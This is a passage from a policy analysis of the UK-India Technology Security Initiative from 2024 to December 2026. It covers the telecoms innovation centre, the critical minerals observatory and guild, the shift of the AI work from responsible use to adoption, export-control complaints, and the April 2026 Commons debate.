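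Outside government, Computing, drawing on the factsheet, reported in one sentence that both countries were committed to "safe and responsible AI". techUK also described the plans for work on bias. It said that it had been "a key player" in the first two meetings of a UK-India working group on responsible AI, so some joint work on the subject was already under way. techUK treated bias as a subject for joint research and did not suggest that the TSI would place any limits on AI developers.

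The law firm Akin Gump included the launch in its tracker of AI law and regulation, under the title *UK and India Launch Collaborative Technology Security Initiative* (2024). Its summary describes a plan for the two countries to work together on AI, advanced materials and semiconductors, and mentions no new rules for companies.

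## What was done with the plans, August 2024 to December 2026

The deputy national security advisers first met to review the TSI in London at the end of January 2025, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. The meeting came six months after Lammy's announcement, as the factsheet required. On the same timetable, the deputies should have held three more reviews by July 2026. The main official accounts of the TSI from July 2025, October 2025 and April 2026 do not mention any. The governments never promised to publicise these meetings, so the deputies may have kept to the schedule in private.

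### The first year

In February 2025 the two countries held their first joint conference on AI, in Bengaluru. The factsheet had promised a conference alongside the competitions to find bias in AI systems, but this event seems to have covered more than that. The UK government said it had advanced responsible AI. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (2026), the Labour MP Dan Aldridge described it as a conference on "AI opportunities".

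The British description comes from a statement for the TSI's first anniversary, which The Tribune's *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025) summarises. The government's list of results also included the £7 million telecoms research programme, joint work between SONIC Labs and India's Centre for Development of Telematics, and the completed first phase of the critical minerals observatory. All three were among the firmer promises of 2024.

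The claim about women's health was weaker. The government said in the anniversary statement that a partnership between Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research and India's Department of Biotechnology had strengthened technology in this field. Nine months later Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, described the link between the two bodies as a letter of intent, which usually comes before the work starts.

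The two governments also set up the promised channel for licensing problems that year. On 3 June 2025 the top civil servants of the two foreign ministries, Oliver Robbins and Vikram Misri, met in Delhi for their annual consultations. These included the first "Strategic Exports and Technology Cooperation Dialogue", according to the UK government's *UK and India hold high level dialogue in Delhi*. The dialogue had the modest aims of helping each side understand the other's system and agreeing on areas for later cooperation. It gave the channel a name and a place in senior-level talks, neither of which the factsheet had specified.

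### Complaints from Carnegie India and industry

The dialogue took place less than three weeks after Chaudhuri and colleagues recommended something very similar. Officials had probably planned it already, but some would have known the argument, because senior officials were among the sixty people at a closed discussion the think tank held with King's College London.

Besides the missing strategic rationale, Carnegie India worried most that civil servants were driving the TSI without enough support from politicians. Biden and Modi had both taken a personal interest in iCET. Chaudhuri and colleagues thought companies and researchers would need the same clear backing before they committed to risky, long-term joint projects. Carnegie India wanted a few very ambitious projects, such as editing genes inside a patient's body or making chips from materials one atom thick.

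Chaudhuri and colleagues also explained why British export controls can be harder to predict than American ones. The American rules are strict, but applicants can judge their chances from a long history of decisions. Britain's export control law dates only from 2002, so its licensing unit has a shorter record. The unit exempts the very earliest research, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found the boundary "fairly subjective".

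On 15 July techUK (2025) and the Confederation of Indian Industry made five requests of the two governments, including wider export licences, a research roadmap aimed at specific products, and changes to Britain's High Potential Individual visa, which is for graduates of leading foreign universities. They also suggested a centre in India modelled on Britain's Catapults, which give companies laboratories and expert help to turn research into products. Carnegie India had proposed two such centres, one for chips and one for biotechnology.

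The fifth request was for a formal dialogue between industry and government to track progress on the other four. This was reasonable, because companies outside the reviews had no regular way to find out which projects were late.

### Vision 2035 and a shorter list of priorities

Modi and Starmer endorsed a new ten-year plan, Vision 2035, in London on 24 July 2025, exactly one year after the launch of the TSI. The two countries signed their trade agreement the same day, having concluded negotiations in May.

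Under Vision 2035, which PMIndia published, the TSI would focus on three of its seven technologies (telecoms, AI and critical minerals) while "laying the ground for future collaboration" on semiconductors, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced materials. The lower priority for semiconductors and quantum technology roughly matches the 2024 promises, which had been less firm for those two.

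Biotechnology fits awkwardly in the second group, because Vision 2035 has a paragraph of specific plans for it and the two countries soon announced new partnerships. Those announced in October 2025 included genomics work between the British company Oxford Nanopore and an Indian government laboratory. Vision 2035 also lists cyber security as one of the TSI's fields, whereas the factsheet had treated it as a topic within telecoms and chips.

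The two countries promised regular talks on export licensing, including for defence and aerospace, but did not commit to relaxing any particular control. They also responded only partly on Catapults, mentioning links between such programmes but not building one in India.

The foreign ministers were to review the whole plan every year. Jaishankar and Yvette Cooper, by then Foreign Secretary, held the first review in Delhi on 4 June 2026. According to News On AIR's *EAM Dr S Jaishankar, UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper review progress* (2026), they expressed satisfaction with the TSI's work, including on AI and critical minerals. Such statements are usual at these meetings and give little information about any one project.

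### A telecoms centre with real money

Starmer made his first official visit to India on 8 and 9 October 2025. In the UK government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025), he and Modi welcomed the establishment of three bodies under the TSI: a Connectivity and Innovation Centre for telecoms, a Joint Centre for AI, and an industry guild for critical minerals. India's list of results from the visit, published by PMIndia, included all three and the observatory's second phase.

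The Connectivity and Innovation Centre has the clearest budget. The two governments committed an initial £24 million over four years, more than three times the sum announced for telecoms research at the launch. The centre's research covers AI in telecoms networks, cybersecurity, and non-terrestrial networks, mainly satellite links that can reach places without masts or cables. The UK government's *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre* (2025) names BT, Ericsson and Nokia as industrial partners that plan to contribute to the research.

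The centre is an addition to the 2024 plans, as the factsheet had not promised one. It also partly addresses techUK's complaint that the first telecoms money was aimed mostly at universities. UKRI's *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India* lists shared test networks and partnerships between companies and universities among the things the funding will support. The centre's research results will take longer to judge, as its first four years run until about 2029.

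### The minerals observatory and the guild

The observatory is the best example of a 2024 promise that the two countries kept and then expanded. Its first phase was complete by July 2025, when the British government announced £1.8 million for a second phase. Narayan told MPs in April 2026 that the figure was £1.5 million, but corrected this to £1.8 million in writing in Hansard the next day.

The second phase includes more data on how minerals move from mines to finished products, and a satellite campus at IIT (ISM) Dhanbad. The institute's director and Cambridge's Mukesh Kumar signed a letter of intent for the campus during Starmer's visit, according to the University of Cambridge's *Prime Minister’s visit to India highlights Cambridge-led UK–India collaboration on critical minerals*.

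Cooper launched a "Global Supply Chain Observatory" for critical minerals in Delhi in June 2026. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* describes it as an AI tool that shows mineral flows in real time and finds weak points in supply chains. The observatory is evidently the same project under a longer name, so the governments had publicised it at least three times in a year. Modi welcomed the launch when he met Starmer in France later that month and spoke of "steady progress" under the TSI, according to PMIndia's *PM's meeting with Prime Minister of UK* (2026).

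India was to provide £1.2 million for the Dhanbad campus. A mining centre backed by a company in Gujarat would add £600,000 for work on rare earths, according to the University of Cambridge's *Strengthening UK-India ties on critical minerals*. Together, these sums match the £1.8 million budget for the second phase, so Indian organisations may be paying for all of it.

The guild is meant to bring companies together to process minerals, attract investment and improve how projects raise money. Peter Kyle, who had welcomed the TSI as technology minister in 2024 and was now business secretary, chaired a guild meeting during the October visit. In April 2026 Aldridge told MPs that the governments were still "establishing" the guild, while Narayan spoke as if it was already working and promised to consider its feedback. Neither described a deal or investment that had resulted from it.

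### The security advisers and the Commons debate, April 2026

Doval and Jonathan Powell, Barrow's successor, reviewed the TSI in Delhi on 23 April 2026 as part of their annual strategic dialogue, which also covered terrorism, Sikh separatists in Britain, defence industry and the wars in Ukraine and West Asia. According to ThePrint's *India-UK discuss tech, terror & security as both NSAs meet* (2026), they noted advances in telecoms, minerals and AI, the three priorities of Vision 2035, and agreed to expand work in the TSI's other four fields.

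Indian officials also pointed to a new semiconductor plant in Odisha, in eastern India, which involves British and Indian firms. The plant would go considerably beyond the factsheet's plans for chips. But ThePrint describes it as a milestone in India-UK relations generally, and it is unclear whether the TSI helped bring it about.

Five days later Narayan told MPs the NSAs had agreed that the next phase "must prioritise business engagement and growth". ThePrint's account omits this, so the emphasis on growth may again have been mainly British.

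Narayan was responding to a debate that Aldridge had called after a trip to India with the Business and Trade Committee. He defended the TSI largely on economic grounds, saying that it was "not just about geopolitical security" and would create jobs throughout Britain. He told MPs that Indian investment had already created over 1,800 jobs, and that a further £1.3 billion had followed Starmer's visit to Mumbai. These figures are for Indian investment as a whole, and he did not say how much of it the TSI had brought in.

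By then, the record on Carnegie India's criticisms was mixed. The complaint about political support was much weaker, because both prime ministers had publicly backed the TSI twice in 2025. In *Next Chapter of India-UK Partnership in Science*, VijayRaghavan saw Starmer's visit as a move beyond traditional cooperation to "a formalised, high-stakes alignment".

The strategic rationale was clearer than before but still broad. Aldridge argued that Britain needed partners such as India because China had "enormous leverage" through its control of mineral refining. Narayan agreed that partnership with India was a strategic necessity and spoke of securing supply chains. These are good reasons to work with India on minerals, but they are little help in choosing between, say, a quantum laboratory and a chip project. Carnegie India had wanted a rationale that would guide such choices.

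Nobody in the debate mentioned export controls, which had been the most specific complaint from both researchers and companies. Narayan also did not offer industry a formal way to track progress. In June 2026 Nasscom, the trade body for India's IT industry, set up a council to advise the Indian High Commission in London on the technology partnership, according to IANS's *Nasscom forms Technology Advisory Council to boost India-UK tech partnership* (2026). The council gives Indian companies a route to their own diplomats, but techUK had asked for a dialogue in which both governments would be accountable to industry in both countries.

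### AI: from responsible use to adoption

Vision 2035 and the October 2025 joint statement both refer to a joint centre for AI. It is probably the successor to the Centre for Responsible AI that the governments had hoped for in 2024, which neither document mentions.

The centre's purpose changed along with its name. Vision 2035 said the new centre would promote "trusted real world AI innovations and widespread adoption", partly through open-source tools that companies in both countries could use. In October the prime ministers restored the word "responsible" and listed the centre's fields as health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology. But they still emphasised putting AI to use, whereas the factsheet had begun with research and recommendations.

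Narayan told MPs in April 2026 that the centre had already delivered "several joint AI innovation projects". He listed the areas they covered, including healthcare and agriculture, but did not name any project. Earlier in the same debate, Aldridge had said that the governments "have agreed to establish" the centre, suggesting that it did not yet exist. As the minister, Narayan was in a better position to know, but the joint statement gives no budget, host or location for the AI centre, though it gives a sum for the telecoms centre.

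The bias competitions and the expert report promised in the factsheet do not appear in Vision 2035, the joint statement or the minister's speech to MPs. Bias came up in the Commons debate only when Aldridge listed it among subjects the two countries could share expertise on. The governments may have done some of this work without announcing it in those documents or in Parliament, but it was clearly not among the results they most wanted to publicise.

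Early in 2026, Narayan went to an AI summit in Delhi with 18 British companies and 13 universities, and three Indian companies promised to expand in Britain.

He returned in December, after Starmer had left office, and on the 3rd announced the winners of a UK-India AI Adoption Accelerator, which pairs British developers with Indian companies willing to try their products. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) describes four pilots. In one, Exception will work with Infosys to test AI agents for regulated industries. In two others, both with HCL Technology, Vortex IQ will look for income that firms have earned but failed to collect, and Network Science will connect company systems to several AI models.

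The fourth pilot is closest to the factsheet's language about safe and trustworthy AI. Disseqt AI, which checks whether AI systems work as they should, will try out ways of stress-testing and monitoring AI agents at the Indian financial company CRED. The work is useful, but it concerns one company's systems and is not a joint government programme for testing the most advanced models. All four pilots had only just been announced, so none had results yet.

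The governments and the Indian company Eros Innovation also launched a youth hackathon in which British and Indian students would build AI tools for industry. Applications were to open in 2027.

Narayan went further in an interview the same day at the Global Technology Summit in Delhi, reported by Webindia123. He named AI security as the third priority for work with India, after semiconductors and AI adoption, and said the trust between the two countries would let them "do a lot more together". He also wanted G20 countries to agree on technical standards for AI guardrails (limits on what AI systems can do) and thought Britain and India could lead this effort. The factsheet had promised cooperation in the G20, but not on this subject.

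He also suggested that the two countries could work on moving to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, which the quantum plans of 2024 had left out. He gave no budget or timetable for this or for his suggestions on AI security.
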